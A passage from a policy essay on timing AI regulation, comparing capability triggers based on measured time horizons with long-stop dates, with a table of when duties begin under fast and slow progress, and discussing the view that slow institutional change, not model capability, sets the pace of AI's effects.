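Governments can also back a trigger with a long-stop date. In the cyberattack example, they might require companies to have the safeguards six months after a model passes 25 hours or in month 12, whichever is earlier.

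| | Duty begins, fast progress | Time horizon then | Duty begins, slow progress | Time horizon then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews every 7.2 months | Month 13 | 127 hours | Month 20 | 75 hours |
| Trigger, accurate tests | Month 11 | 80 hours | Month 15 | 45 hours |
| Trigger, tests show half the true horizon | Month 14 | 160 hours | Month 22 | 91 hours |
| Trigger and long-stop, accurate tests | Month 11 | 80 hours | Month 12 | 33 hours |
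| Trigger and long-stop, tests show half the true horizon | Month 12 | 101 hours | Month 12 | 33 hours |

The long-stop, a date on which the duty begins if nobody acts, is most useful when the tests are bad. It cannot make the tests accurate and does not change who measures the models, but it limits how much a company can gain by delaying or weakening the tests. Governments make the main decision when they choose the date.

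Choosing the date requires a forecast. If the best models are now at h and the dangerous level is H, they should reach it in

d × log2(H/h) months

This gives 11 months at the faster rate and 21 at the slower, so month 12 is close to the pessimistic end. If progress is slow, companies will have built the safeguards nine months before they needed them. That may be acceptable for better protection of model weights, which also helps against other threats, but would be harder to defend for a ban on releasing models. Forecasts are also unreliable. In January 2026, Cotra's middle forecast for the end of the year was a 24-hour time horizon, and by March she thought that was much too low. In November, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours, though on a different set of tasks.

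Companies fairly object to triggers because they need to know when to hire people and change products. EU lawmakers rejected a start date tied to the availability of standards partly for this reason. In the cyberattack example, a trigger alone could start the duty anywhere from month 11 to month 22, but adding the long-stop narrows this to months 11 and 12. The six months' notice also helps companies plan.

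The main reason to prefer a long-stop date to a trigger alone is probably that the duty is harder to avoid. Under a trigger alone, a company needs only an inconclusive test. With a long-stop, the obvious way to avoid the duty is to persuade governments to act together to move the date, although lawmakers do sometimes move dates, as the EU did in 2026.

### Institutions that change more slowly than models

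All of these designs assume that capability sets the pace of AI's effects. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) disagree in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect models to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think the timing will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on capability. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Two of them argued in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), that adoption lags decades behind innovation in fields where safety is critical.

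They also see a growing gap between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers that AI agents had written. If they are right, a timetable based on time horizons would lead governments to rewrite many rules long before much had changed in hospitals or schools.

Rules about how organizations use AI would follow a different timetable. Governments could review them every year or two, looking at how many hospitals or employers use a system, what has gone wrong and whether inspectors can cope. A trigger could be a certain share of hospitals relying on AI for diagnosis, or a run of serious incidents. This would be easier on small governments and more predictable for companies.

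But it suits some dangers badly. A hacker with access to a model like Astra does not have to wait for a hospital to reorganize, and an AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends. Capability still seems the better guide for these dangers, even if its measures are poor.

Kapoor and colleagues want serious reform and do not see slow institutions as a reason to wait. They call resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. The warning-level formula also supports starting early. Suppose hospitals and power companies need two years to prepare for attacks by an 80-hour model. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the warning level is about a hundredth of 80 hours, or 47 minutes. The best public models had reached about an hour on METR's tasks by March 2025. For preparations that take this long, a trigger would come too late or would already have been met,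 so governments would do better to give hospitals and power companies a calendar date now.
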